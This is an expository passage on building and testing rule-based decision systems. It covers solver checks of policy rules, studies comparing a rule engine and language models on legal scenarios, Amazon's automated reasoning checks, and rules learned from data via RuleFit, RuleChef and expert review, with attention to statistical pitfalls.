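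A gap is a case that no rule covers. If one rule handles purchases below 10,000 euros and another handles those above, a solver searching for an amount that neither covers will return exactly 10,000. To check whether a rule can ever fire, the developer has the solver search for a case that meets its conditions. If a rule for purchases above 50,000 euros is in a section limited to purchases below 20,000, the solver can prove that no such case exists. A solver can also compare two drafts by searching for a case where they differ. Given the two readings of the purchasing policy, it would return a supplier under investigation.

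Like simpler consistency checks, the solver will not flag a rule that omits clause 9 if the team never read that clause.

### The Aethis study

Simpson, Kozak and Doake are all affiliated with Aethis, which makes the engine they tested. The July 2026 version of their study covers 225 scenarios in four domains. Two domains are real requirements for British naturalisation, with 56 scenarios on knowledge of life in the UK and 43 on English. The other two use invented texts, with 68 scenarios on spacecraft crews and 58 on construction insurance. The language models and the engine both received the applicant's data as typed fields. The models also received the legal text, while the engine received a set of rules prepared in advance.

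The engine gave the expected answer in all 225 scenarios. The strongest language models also made no mistakes on the two naturalisation requirements, which contain alternatives but no deep chains of exceptions. On the spacecraft law, some of them did worse:

| Correct answers out of 68 | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68 | not retested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 | 67 |
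| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 | 60 |
| GPT-5-mini | 51 | not retested |

In March, all seven errors by Opus 4.6 were wrongful rejections. Simpson and colleagues ran each of the seven scenarios ten times and never got a correct answer, so chance does not explain the errors. By April, only one error remained, though the model name was the same and Anthropic had announced no new version. GPT-5.4 also improved, getting 56 of 58 insurance scenarios right in March and all 74 of an enlarged set in April. Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse in April, but the difference of two scenarios could easily be chance.

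Simpson and colleagues conclude that the providers changed the models without announcing it. That is plausible, but they could not inspect the models, and faults in test software can produce similar shifts. They had already corrected one earlier figure, from 27% to 64%, because their software had cut off some answers, and they withdrew another because they could not reproduce it. Whatever the cause, an organisation that had approved a model based on the March figures would have had to test it again.

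Simpson and colleagues also tried to fix the March errors with a revised prompt that told Opus 4.6 to evaluate each exemption independently. Wrongful rejections fell from 7 to 4, but the model now wrongly accepted 20 applicants, including some with 499 flight hours where the law requires 500. The number of correct answers fell from 61 to 44. They tested only this one prompt, however, and had not yet run their announced test of three others by July.

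#### What the perfect score means

The engine's score of 225 out of 225 shows only that it ran its rules without error, because Simpson and colleagues took the expected answers from those same rules. They acknowledge this. If the rules had misstated the Act, the engine would still have scored 100%, and a language model that applied the Act correctly would have lost marks.

No independent expert has checked the scenarios or their expected answers, either. Doake, an immigration solicitor, wrote the naturalisation scenarios, but a non-lawyer wrote the insurance ones. The scenarios on life in the UK are also very easy to get right. Applicants meet this requirement if they are under 18 or at least 65, have passed the Life in the UK test, or have a medical or discretionary exemption. Only three of the 56 scenarios describe someone who fails, so a program that accepted everyone would score 95%.

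Language models did not write the rules for the 225 scenarios, so the scenarios also do not test rule drafting by a model, the step that matters most in practice. Simpson and colleagues use a model to draft rules in their product, and they call this drafting the bottleneck.

Their second experiment is more informative because it includes drafting the rules and uses answers written by other people. It uses nine tasks from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks. Three were chosen because they suit the engine, and six were drawn at random. For each task, the Aethis software drafted rules from the task description, Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts from each case, and the engine applied the rules. The comparison covers 949 cases.

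| Correct answers | Three chosen tasks (99 cases) | Six random tasks (850 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Engine with Sonnet 4.6 | 96 (97%) | 804 (95%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 75 (76%) | 796 (94%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 88 (89%) | 791 (93%) |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 89 (90%) | 506 (60%) |

Across all nine tasks, the engine's lead over each model is statistically significant, but on the six random tasks, chance could explain its lead over the two Claude models. GPT-5.4's low score on those six tasks is due in large part to the prompt format. On one task, removing the worked examples from the prompt raised its score from 83 to 143 correct answers out of 154, compared with 150 for the engine.

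The gains are clearest on the three chosen tasks, but the evidence there is also the weakest, because the developers adjusted the engine's hints using the full set of test cases, including the ones they later scored. The models working alone got LegalBench's standard prompts and no such tuning. The pattern still makes sense, because the chosen tasks require combining several conditions, which an engine does reliably. Most of the randomly selected tasks involve a single question about a clause, and the engine mostly passes on the model's answer.

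In April, GPT-5.4 with a low reasoning setting already matched the engine on 20 deliberately difficult insurance scenarios, while the other three configurations tested got 18 or 19 right. Newer models may have closed the remaining gaps. The better argument for the engine is that a fixed set of rules will give the same results next month. But if a language model reads the applicant's documents and fills in the fields, an unannounced change to that model can still change the decision.

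### How often translation into logic goes wrong

A test of Amazon's service measured translation errors more directly. The service translates the policy into rules once, then translates every chatbot answer into logical claims. Three language models translate each answer independently, and by default the service approves the answer only if all three translations agree and the answer follows from the rules.

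An and colleagues, most of whom work for Amazon, tested the service on 563 answers to questions about policy documents and ran each answer three times. They compared the service with language models that simply judged the answers. Nobody had corrected the translated policies by hand.

| | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Other answers approved (of 558) | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
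| Amazon's service | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| The same with one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Model as judge, three votes must agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% |
| Model as judge, one vote with extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 7.3% |

The service's recall was 14.9%, so it failed to approve about 85% of the correct answers. Its overall accuracy was 42.4%. An and colleagues emphasise its "soundness" of 99.4%, which is the share of all 1,689 decisions that were not wrong approvals. There were ten wrong approvals. A program that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure, as they more or less acknowledge, and the service avoids wrong approvals mostly by approving few answers. The last column is more relevant to someone who relies on an approval, and there the service is only slightly better than a language model acting as judge.

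That can be reasonable if the remaining answers go back for revision or to a person, as An and colleagues intend. But the service detected only about one correct response in seven on these policies, which fits poorly with its advertising. AWS claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and repeated the 99% figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

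Correcting the translation by hand helps. For the airline's refund policy, several hours of work raised recall from 25% to 45.5% and cut wrong approvals from two to none on 62 test answers. Only 18 of these should have been refused, so the true rate of wrong approvals could still be above 10%. The people correcting the translation had also seen about two thirds of the tests.

The correction work showed that translation tends to fail by dropping the exceptions to a general rule. The policy opens by stating that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and lists exceptions much later. The translation repeatedly made this opening statement an absolute rule, as a team would if it encoded clause 4 of the purchasing policy without clause 9.

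Amrollahi and colleagues at Stanford University looked for such errors in 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A language model translated each rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again, and an SMT solver checked whether the two logical versions were equivalent. Before any repair, they were equivalent for 44.7% to 66.2% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. Repeated repairs raised this to 85% to 95% with the best setup for each.

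A correct first translation can fail the round trip if an error occurs on the way back, and a wrong one can pass if both versions omit the same condition. A separate language model compared the English texts and found signs of changed meaning in about 16% of the rules that had passed, though Amrollahi and colleagues consider its judgments noisy. Exceptions were among the rules that were hard to repair. The translating model tended to restate an exception as a positive duty and then encode the opposite of the original. The experiment treated each rule in isolation, so it did not test exceptions located in other sections, which caused the trouble at the airline.

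AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announces a function that works out the changes a policy needs to pass its tests. If no test case includes a supplier under investigation, the tests give such a function no basis for correcting the misread purchasing rule. It may also overfit the rules to the test cases, so the final test needs held-out cases.

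### Terms that call for judgment

Some legal terms are open-textured, meaning that no list of conditions fixes in advance everything they cover. "Reasonable" is the standard example. A rule can require a claimant to report a change "within a reasonable time", but an engine cannot evaluate this unless someone supplies either a number of days or a verdict on the particular case. Amazon's own method has this limit, and HKU SPACE's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025) warns that it is unsuitable for subjective decisions that need human judgment.

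Ambiguity is a narrower problem, because an ambiguous sentence has only a few readings and someone can choose between them. The airline's policy says that passengers "may be entitled" to a refund after a delay of at least five hours. An and colleagues could not tell whether this includes passengers who took the delayed flight. Comparing independent translations can help find such sentences. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) reports that disagreements between translations of the same medical device requirement exposed hidden ambiguities. Agreement is weaker evidence that a sentence is unambiguous, since several models may share a reading that a court would reject.

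Whoever has authority over the text should decide how to interpret it, subject to the courts. For the refund policy this is the airline, and for a benefit regulation it is the responsible ministry or agency. The developer and the language model have no such authority, but the rules will contain their interpretation if nobody else chooses one. If a programmer encodes "a reasonable time" as 30 days, that limit applies to every claimant, and the trace will later show it as if it came from the statute.

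If the authority wants a fixed number, it can issue one as guidance. The team stores it as a separate rule with its own source, so officials can see that the number is an interpretation of the law, not part of it. A fixed number treats everyone alike and lets people predict the outcome. But it produces bad results in cases its authors did not foresee, such as a claimant who spent those 30 days in hospital, so the rules need a way to send such cases to a person.

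The alternative is to make the judgment itself a field. In the naturalisation rules of Simpson and colleagues, one of the four fields on life in the UK records whether an official has used the discretion to waive the test. The engine applies the official's decision without assessing whether the waiver is justified. This keeps the judgment with the person the law entrusts with it, but two officials may judge the same facts differently, as the users of CFILE did with its questions about loans. Written examples of past judgments can reduce these differences. If the organisation uses a language model to fill in the field and save time, the model's output replaces the official's judgment, and the fixed rules do not make that output more reliable.

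## Learning rules from data and testing them

The payments company can translate a text into rules only if the text states the criterion. No policy defines a suspicious payment, so the company also has to look for rules in its past cases. It can find them with a conventional learning algorithm or have a language model propose them. Either method will produce many more candidates than the company should keep, and the hard part is predicting which will still hold for next month's payments.

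### Rules from decision trees

A decision tree sorts cases by asking a series of yes/no questions. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, introduced RuleFit, which grows several hundred small trees and turns the path to each point in a tree into a rule. It grows them by boosting, so each new tree corrects some of the errors that the earlier ones left. Suppose one tree asks whether the supplier joined the register less than 30 days ago and then, for new suppliers only, whether the amount exceeds 9,000 euros. It yields four rules:

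- r₁: the supplier is new
- r₂: the supplier is not new
- r₃: the supplier is new AND the amount exceeds 9,000 euros
- r₄: the supplier is new AND the amount is 9,000 euros or less

A tree with *t* end points yields 2(*t* − 1) rules, and the 333 trees in Friedman and Popescu's examples produced about 2,000. RuleFit treats each rule as a variable that is 1 when a case satisfies it and 0 otherwise, and fits one weighted sum:

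F(x) = a₀ + Σ aₖrₖ(x) + Σ bⱼxⱼ

The second sum contains the original variables, with extreme values trimmed, because a straight-line relationship would otherwise take many rules to imitate. The fitted weights minimise

total prediction error on the training cases + λ × (Σ|aₖ| + Σ|bⱼ|).

The added term, called a lasso penalty, grows as weights move away from zero. A weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero reduces the prediction error by more than λ per unit. If λ is 10 and a rule would reduce the error by only 8 per unit, the rule drops out. The fit typically removes 80% to 90% of the terms. The analyst chooses λ by testing several values on cases outside the training data.

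Suppose the company uses an error measure that makes F the sum *z* from its earlier regression, and the fit leaves

F = −3 + 1.5r₁ + 2.5r₃.

A payment of 9,900 euros to a nine-day-old supplier satisfies both rules, so *z* is 1 and the score is about 0.73. A payment of 2,000 euros to the same supplier scores 0.18, and a payment of 9,900 euros to a long-standing supplier scores 0.05. The earlier regression gave an amount just under the limit the same weight for every supplier, whereas RuleFit can give a large amount weight only when the supplier is new.

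On 100 simulated problems, RuleFit was slightly more accurate on average than the best tree ensembles Friedman and Popescu tested. In *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre*, Fokkema (2017) compared a later implementation of RuleFit with other methods on four benchmark datasets. The later implementation was about as accurate as random forests, a popular kind of tree ensemble, while using fewer variables, and it did better than the original RuleFit program.

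Readability is harder to judge. Friedman and Popescu fitted RuleFit to house prices in 506 Boston neighbourhoods and got 215 terms with non-zero weights, too many to take in at once. They therefore ranked the rules by importance, |aₖ| × √(sₖ(1 − sₖ)), where aₖ is the rule's weight, here in thousands of dollars, and sₖ is the share of cases that satisfy it. The top rule added about $10,100 to the predicted price of neighbourhoods that were very close to employment centres, had few poor residents and had a *high* ratio of pupils to teachers. It covered only five neighbourhoods, all in Back Bay or Beacon Hill. Its importance was 10.1 × √(0.0099 × 0.9901), or about 1.0, just above the 0.95 of a rule that covered 23% of the neighbourhoods. Elsewhere in the model, a high ratio of pupils to teachers went with lower prices. An expert would probably reject the top rule as a claim about schools, although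 it describes those five neighbourhoods correctly.

Rules in a weighted sum also depend on one another. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that one patient may satisfy several rules, some of which conflict, and that the number of rules grows very quickly when there are many input variables. A clinician who rates a single rule sees only part of its effect, because its weight describes what it adds to the others. If she deletes it, someone has to refit the rest. Shorter rule sets reduce both problems. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) describes a method that can also shorten individual rules. It reports that the method consistently beat RuleFit at extracting small rule sets, and that the margin was wider for deeper trees.

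### Rules from a language model

RuleFit can only split on variables that are already in a table. A language model can propose rules for plain text because it has learned, for example, that a capitalised word after "Mr" is usually a name. *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) describes a program that has a language model write such rules and then tests them itself. The main test uses decisions of the European Court of Human Rights in which human annotators had marked all personal information. The rules have to find the same information, so that a court could remove it before publishing the text.

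In the first step, synthesis, the model receives a description of the task and a sample of marked passages, and writes rules as regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. One pattern finds "no." followed by a number such as 6210/73 and labels the number as a code. If there are several classes, the model gets a separate prompt for each, with counter-examples from the others. The program discards any pattern that does not run or that matches arbitrary text.

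The program then applies the rules to the marked passages and clusters the failures. A rule can miss a passage, mark one it should not, or give it the wrong type. Hundreds of documents produce thousands of failures, far too many to fit in a prompt, so the model receives the count for each cluster and a few examples. One entry might show that the rules missed 84 codes, including "nos. 6210/73 and 6877/75", which the pattern above does not match because of the plural "nos."

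In response, the model writes a patch, which can add, change or delete rules. The program has set aside 20% of the marked passages as a development set, which the model does not see when it writes patches. A patch is kept only if it raises precision or does not lower F1 on the development set. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. As stated, this test accepts a patch that gains a little precision and loses a lot of recall, so someone should still monitor recall.

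After the last round, the program runs each rule alone on the development set and records its precision. When two rules match the same piece of text, the program uses the one with the higher priority, or the one with the higher precision if their priorities are equal. Finally, the program removes each rule in turn and leaves it out if F1 does not fall. Only the remaining rules run on new documents. They take 0.6 milliseconds per document, compared with about 1.5 seconds for querying the language model directly.

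Kovács and colleagues measured what each step contributes. They separated types that follow a format (codes, dates and quantities) from types that depend on meaning, such as persons, places and organisations. In the last two rows of the table, they used the language model a second time, to steer the patches, criticise rules and merge redundant ones.

| Procedure | F1, format types | F1, meaning types | Rules | Model calls |
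|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules written in one shot | 74.2 | 7.4 | 31 | 8 |
| With refinement | 63.2 | 38.2 | 38 | 12 |
| With refinement and held-out acceptance | 83.5 | 44.4 | 36 | 14 |
| Same, with a coordinating model, 3 rounds | 80.9 | 35.9 | 21 | 19 |
| Same, with a coordinating model, 8 rounds | 81.7 | 47.8 | 9 | 33 |

Refinement alone made the format rules worse. The model wrote patterns that fitted the failures it was shown, and nothing stopped these patterns from breaking rules that already worked. Adding the acceptance test raised F1 on format types by 20 points and required two more calls. The differences among the last three rows are less certain because each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of some configurations varied by about 3 points either way, even on format types. All the experiments used English text and the Kimi-K2 family of models, so it is unclear how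 far the results depend on that family.

On the benchmark's official test of 127 complete decisions, a set of 22 learned rules found 72% of all the marked passages and 83% of those that identify a person directly. A neural network trained for the task found 92% of all the marked passages, with higher precision. A court that relied on the rules alone would leave about one in six direct identifiers in the published text. The rules would be more useful as a first pass before a person or a stronger model checks the text.

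#### Correcting a rule in one sentence

Readable rules allow repairs that are hard to make in a neural network. The rule for quantities was marking case numbers such as 1432/03, so Kovács and colleagues attached a sentence telling the model never to match number/number patterns. They wrote one sentence each for two other faulty rules and ran a single repair round, which took 92 seconds and two calls. F1 for quantities rose from 5.7 to 35.6, and the classes for the other two rules gained 3.4 and 0.6 points.

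F1 for demographic attributes, which nobody had criticised, fell from 40.4 to 37.7. Kovács and colleagues do not explain the drop. The model may have edited rules unrelated to the criticism, or a changed rule may now mark text that a demographic rule used to mark. A reviewer who checked only the three corrected classes would have missed the drop, which is a good reason to rerun the whole test set after every correction.

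### Learning from another model's answers

RuleChef can also learn rules without human labels. In what Kovács and colleagues call observation mode, it records users' questions to a language model and the model's answers, then learns rules that reproduce those answers. Once a rule covers a question, the organisation can use the rule instead of calling the model.

They tested this on customer queries to a bank, which the system had to sort by purpose. The model being observed correctly sorted 98% of 200 test queries.

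| Calls observed | Rules | Queries covered | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 20.5% | 92.7% |
| 25 | 24 | 42.5% | 95.3% |
| 50 | 40 | 49.5% | 96.0% |

After 50 calls, the rules cover 99 of the 200 queries and get about 95 right. If the model answers the other 101 with its usual accuracy, the combined system is right on about 194, compared with 196 for the model alone. This halves the number of calls and adds about two errors. The estimate of 194 may be slightly high, since the queries that no rule covers are probably harder. The task is also easy. A logistic regression trained with labels on numerical summaries of the sentences reached 95% accuracy on all the queries.

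An organisation with no labels can't measure this precision, only how often a rule agrees with the observed model. Suppose the model is right on 80% of the cases a rule covers, and the rule agrees with it on 96%. The rule's true precision lies between 76% and 84%, but the organisation would record 96%. Checking a sample of cases by hand would reveal the difference. Without that check, the rules preserve the model's mistakes, and the problem grows if the system keeps adding unchecked rules.

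### How much a good record proves

Before any correction, the quantity rule had a precision of 100%, based on only two matches in the development set. Ranking by raw precision would have placed it above a rule that was right 95 times out of 100.

RuleChef guards against this with the Wilson lower bound, a formula from 1927 that gives a cautious estimate of a true success rate. If *p* is the observed rate in *n* cases, the bound is

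[p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For two right out of two, *p* is 1 and *n* is 2. The first two terms of the numerator give 1 + 0.96, and the square root term takes away 0.96, which leaves 1. The denominator is 1 + 3.84/2, or 2.92, so the bound is 0.34. For 95 out of 100, the numerator is 0.950 + 0.019 − 0.047 = 0.922 and the denominator is 1.038, which gives 0.89. The rule with five known errors therefore ranks far above the one with none.

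For a rule with no errors, the formula simplifies to n/(n + z²). Such a rule needs 31 matches before its bound exceeds that of the rule with 95 correct matches out of 100. The pattern for case numbers, with a precision of 86% on about 22 matches, has a bound of about 0.67, so it too ranks above the quantity rule. That order is right here because many of the quantity rule's false matches were case numbers.

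Rules that let cases through without review need much longer records. If a rule has made no mistakes in *n* cases, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is roughly 3/n. To claim that a rule wrongly releases fewer than one payment in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 cases without an error.

The bound assumes that the cases are independent, which fails if 40 of the matches come from one supplier's invoices. It also assumes that nobody picked the rule because of its record, but rule learning selects rules by their record.

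### Many candidates and one test set

A worthless rule has a 5% chance of passing a test at the 5% level. If an algorithm proposes 1,000 worthless rules and the company tests each one, the company can expect 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 of them to pass.

Worthless rules that survive testing can look impressive. Suppose 2% of payments are faulty and each of 1,000 worthless rules matches 50 payments at random. Each rule will catch one faulty payment on average, but about 18 will catch four or more by luck, and so appear to find faults at four or more times the ordinary rate.

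In a more realistic case, 50 useful rules are hidden among the 1,000 worthless ones, and the test detects 80% of them. The company then accepts 40 useful rules and 50 worthless ones, so more than half of its new rules are worthless. One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, here 1,050. A rule then passes only if a result that good would occur by chance less than once in about 21,000 tries. This excludes nearly all the worthless rules, but also many useful ones supported by little data.

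The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the rules from lowest to highest p-value (the probability of getting a result at least as good by chance), finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/1,050, and accepts the first *k* rules. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5% of the accepted rules are worthless. The company can also retest the 90 rules that passed the first test on new cases, because a worthless rule is unlikely to pass twice by chance. Two or three worthless rules and about 32 useful ones would pass the second test.

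These calculations require the number of candidate rules, which is often unknown. A decision tree compares thousands of possible thresholds before selecting 9,000 euros. An analyst who looks through the data and then tests one promising rule has in effect rejected many others. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) calls this an implicit multiple comparisons problem, which standard significance levels do not account for. For the same reason, a p-value for a RuleFit rule means very little if it is computed on the data that produced the rule.

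#### Why a test set wears out

Held-out data provide a fair test only once. If the company revises its rules after seeing the result and tests them on the same cases again, the rules gradually adapt to those cases. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, using data that contained nothing to learn. They generated 20,000 cases with 10,000 random attributes each, assigned the labels by coin flip, and held out half the cases. They kept the attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both halves, and classified cases by a vote of the 500 strongest. This classifier scored over 63% on the held-out half, although the true accuracy of any classifier on coin flips is 50%. The score was inflated because they had checked all 10,000 attributes against the held-out labels, and the vote combined many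 tiny chance correlations with those labels.

A loop that returns only "accept" or "reject" still leaks information about the test set, though much less. For a rule set fixed in advance, the probability that accuracy measured on *n* held-out cases is wrong by τ or more is at most 2e^(−2τ²n). With 2,000 cases and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, this limit is about 0.00009. After *k* yes/no answers there are 2ᵏ possible histories, and Dwork and colleagues show that the limit grows by at most that factor. It rises to about 0.09 after ten answers and exceeds 1 after 14, at which point it no longer guarantees anything. Real searches usually do less damage than this worst case, but nobody can tell how much less from the reused test set.

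Dwork and colleagues propose a remedy called Thresholdout, a program that controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. If a rule set scores about the same on the training and held-out cases, the program returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they differ, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a limited budget. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) objects that a search with many bad hypotheses would soon use up this budget. Rule learning is usually that kind of search. The paper proposes exploring freely on one set of data and using another to confirm the results before publication.

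RuleChef uses the same development set to choose which patches to keep, rank the rules and select which ones to prune, so the precision stored with each rule is probably a little too high. The F1 scores in the ablation are rightly measured on 600 other passages. An auditor has an advantage over most researchers here because new cases arrive every month. The company can test on the latest month's checked payments and then move them to the training data.

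### Merging learned and expert rules

Most organisations that learn rules from data already have some. *Rulex Platform* (Muselli, Verda and colleagues, 2024) describes a large Italian insurer whose specialists had collected rules for spotting fraudulent car accident claims. The final system combines four of the experts' rules with 71 from the Logic Learning Machine, an algorithm sold by Rulex, which employs all five researchers. (They abbreviate it as LLM, but it is unrelated to language models.) The algorithm converts every variable into yes/no form, builds a logical formula that separates fraudulent from honest claims, and translates the formula back into if-then rules. The team allowed at most five conditions per rule.

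On 41,458 claims outside the training data, the merged rules caught 384 of 440 frauds and wrongly flagged 8,836 honest claims. Recall is 87%, but precision is only about 4%. A random selection of the same size would have contained about 98 frauds, so the rules do help. At 20 minutes a claim, reviewers would spend eight hours per fraud found. Muselli and colleagues summarise the result with the Youden index, which is recall plus the share of honest claims not flagged, minus 1. They state 0.69, but their counts give 0.66. They also do not report how the experts' four rules or the 71 learned ones performed separately, so we cannot tell from this test whether merging them was worthwhile.

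Two of the learned rules that Muselli and colleagues print can conflict. Under one, a claim is honest if its damage class is on a certain list. Under the other, it is fraudulent if the policy began after 16 September 2012 and belongs to one of several classes. The paper does not describe what happens when a claim satisfies both. The date is also a weakness, because as old policies lapse, nearly every policy will meet that condition and the rule will flag whole classes of customers. A person reading the merged list could spot both problems.

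There are two common ways to settle conflicts between rules. In an ordered list, the first matching rule decides, and the trace consists of that rule and the rules above it that did not match. Bayesian Rule Lists learns such an order from data. In a weighted set, the sum of the weights of all matching rules decides, as in RuleFit. Suppose an expert rule exempts suppliers with a framework contract from review, and a learned rule sends payments above 9,000 euros to new suppliers for review. If the expert rule comes first in an ordered list, a payment that matches both rules skips review. In a weighted set, the outcome depends on the weights of all the rules the payment matches, including any beyond these two.

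Language models weigh rules less well than a regression does. In *RLIE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose rules in plain English. One rule was that headlines framing something as a surprising outcome attract more readers. The model then judged whether each rule pointed to yes, pointed to no or did not apply in each case. A logistic regression learned the weights and dropped useless rules, and the model wrote new rules for the cases the regression got most wrong. For the final decision, Yang and colleagues compared the regression with a language model that received the rules in its prompt. Across three models and six tasks, from deceptive reviews to retweets, the regression was the most accurate method or tied for first in 15 of 18 comparisons. Giving the language model the weights as well as the rules lowered its accuracy in 12 of the 18. Even with the regression,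 a language model has to judge every rule on every new case, so the system lacks the fixed behaviour of RuleChef's patterns.

It makes sense to rank rules by measured precision when they predict something, but not when they state a norm. The approval rule may find fraud in only one of every 200 cases it flags, but the company still has to obtain the second approval. Rules of this kind should rank above every learned rule, whatever their precision. An expert's hunch about suspicious suppliers is a prediction, so it can be tested the same way as the learned rules.

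Before merging the two sets of rules, the team has to express them in the same fields, so that "new supplier" means the same number of days in both. A solver can then search for duplicates and for cases that trigger contradictory conclusions. If the team uses weights, it should fit them together for the whole merged set. Two rules that describe the same pattern will then share one weight, which avoids the double counting in eBay's sum of separate lifts. An expert rule about a rare but serious fraud may match only three past payments, so the lasso penalty will probably remove it. The team can exempt expert rules from the penalty, or keep such a rule outside the sum and send the payments it matches straight to a reviewer.

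## Expert review of learned rules

A rule can predict well on held-out data and still do harm when people act on it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a well-known example from the mid-1990s, a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One program learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients.

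The learned rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death fitted the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A system that followed the rule would have sent them home without that treatment, when their risk is much higher. Testing the rule on more held-out data from the same hospitals would only have confirmed it, but a doctor who reads the rule can see the problem at once.

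The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew ways to correct this, but they could not tell what other patterns of this kind the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression for use on patients. The logistic regression model had learned the same asthma pattern, but an editor could set the asthma weight to zero or make it positive.

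Suppose a senior accountant checks every payment above 50,000 euros before it goes out and corrects the mistakes. The records will then show few errors in large payments, and a learning algorithm may produce a rule that exempts them from review. The rule will also look safe when tested on held-out payments, because the accountant checked those too.

### Comparing two rankings

*Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) turned this kind of check into a procedure. It starts with the weighted rules that RuleFit extracts from decision trees. Each rule defines a subgroup, such as patients over 75 with low blood pressure. Experts see the typical value and range of each variable in the rule, both in the subgroup and among all patients. They then rate the subgroup's risk relative to all patients, from 1 (highly decreased) to 5 (highly increased), without seeing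 how many of its members died.

The analyst then ranks the rules twice, by the observed death rate in each subgroup and by the experts' average rating. A large gap between the two ranks means that the experts and the data disagree. The gap counts for more if the experts agree among themselves, so the analyst divides it by the spread of their ratings:

*d* = |rank by data − rank by experts| / standard deviation of the ratings.

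The simplest way to use the result is to drop the rules with the highest *d* and refit the rest. Gennatas and colleagues call this the hard version. In the soft version, every rule stays available but disputed ones need more support from the data. The fitted weights minimise

total prediction error on the training cases + λ × Σ dₖ|aₖ|,

where aₖ is the weight of rule *k*. If λ is zero, the ratings have no effect. If λ is very large, only rules with identical ranks survive.

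This formula is undefined when all the experts give the same answer, because it divides by the standard deviation, which is then zero. The soft model that Gennatas and colleagues fitted avoids this by adding four times the largest standard deviation of any rule to the denominator. They added this term so that the standard deviation could change a rule's penalty by at most 20%, so it matters much less than in the basic formula. They also squared the weights and gave every rule a basic penalty.

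Ranks can exaggerate small differences in ratings. If the experts think that 20 rules make almost no difference to the risk, tiny differences in average rating determine the order of those rules. A rule's expert rank can then be many places from its rank in the data, even though no expert has a strong opinion about it.

### What the disagreements revealed in adult intensive care

Gennatas and colleagues tried the procedure on data from 24,508 patients treated in intensive care at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2008. RuleFit produced 126 rules for predicting death in hospital, and 15 clinicians rated all of them. On the whole, the subgroups that the clinicians considered riskier had higher death rates. The researchers then looked closely at the rules with the largest rank differences.

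One of these rules described patients with very low scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures responsiveness. The clinicians expected more deaths among these patients than the data showed. In the database, patients with a breathing tube had the lowest possible score because staff could not assess how responsive they were. The researchers used a later release of the database to separate these patients from those without a tube. Of 1,236 patients with a score below 8 and no tube, 28% had died, compared with 19% of 6,493 patients with a tube. Researchers using this popular dataset had largely ignored the miscoding.

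The breathing tube was also a hidden confounder, a factor missing from the data that affects both a variable and the outcome. It distorted the rules about the oxygen ratio, which compares the oxygen in a patient's blood with the oxygen in the air the patient breathes. The clinicians correctly rated a high ratio as a good sign, but some learned rules associated it with more deaths than they expected. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. About 60% of patients with a measured ratio had a breathing tube, but almost none of the others did. A rule with a threshold just above the average, such as 336.67, therefore excluded all the filled-in values and selected a group in which most patients had a tube. In that group, 13% of patients with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without one.

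Penalising such a rule reduces the damage, but it is better to record which patients have a breathing tube and refit the model. The rank difference only shows where to look for a problem.

Dropping disputed rules made the model slightly worse on held-out patients from the same data. But it made the model better on the same patients in a rebuilt version of the database, where some values had changed, and on new patients treated between 2008 and 2012. Gennatas and colleagues explain that accidental patterns tend to change over time, whereas the physiology behind the clinicians' ratings does not. A model with the less disputed rules needed about 400 training patients to reach its best performance on the rebuilt data, while one with all the rules needed about 800. But keeping only the 53 least disputed rules lowered performance, presumably because the model had become too simple.

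These results make it hard to choose λ or the number of rules to drop. Disputed rules still work on held-out cases from the same source, so ordinary tuning will set λ to zero. To choose these values, the analyst needs cases from another organisation or a later period, and a further set for the final test.

### A second trial, with children on ventilators

Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, applied the method in two paediatric intensive care units to predict whether a child would be off the ventilator 12 hours later, without needing the breathing tube again within 48 hours. They divided records of 1,436 intubations into four-hour windows. They trained the model on 80% of the intubations in the first unit, then tested it internally on the other 20% and externally on the second unit, which was in a different hospital.

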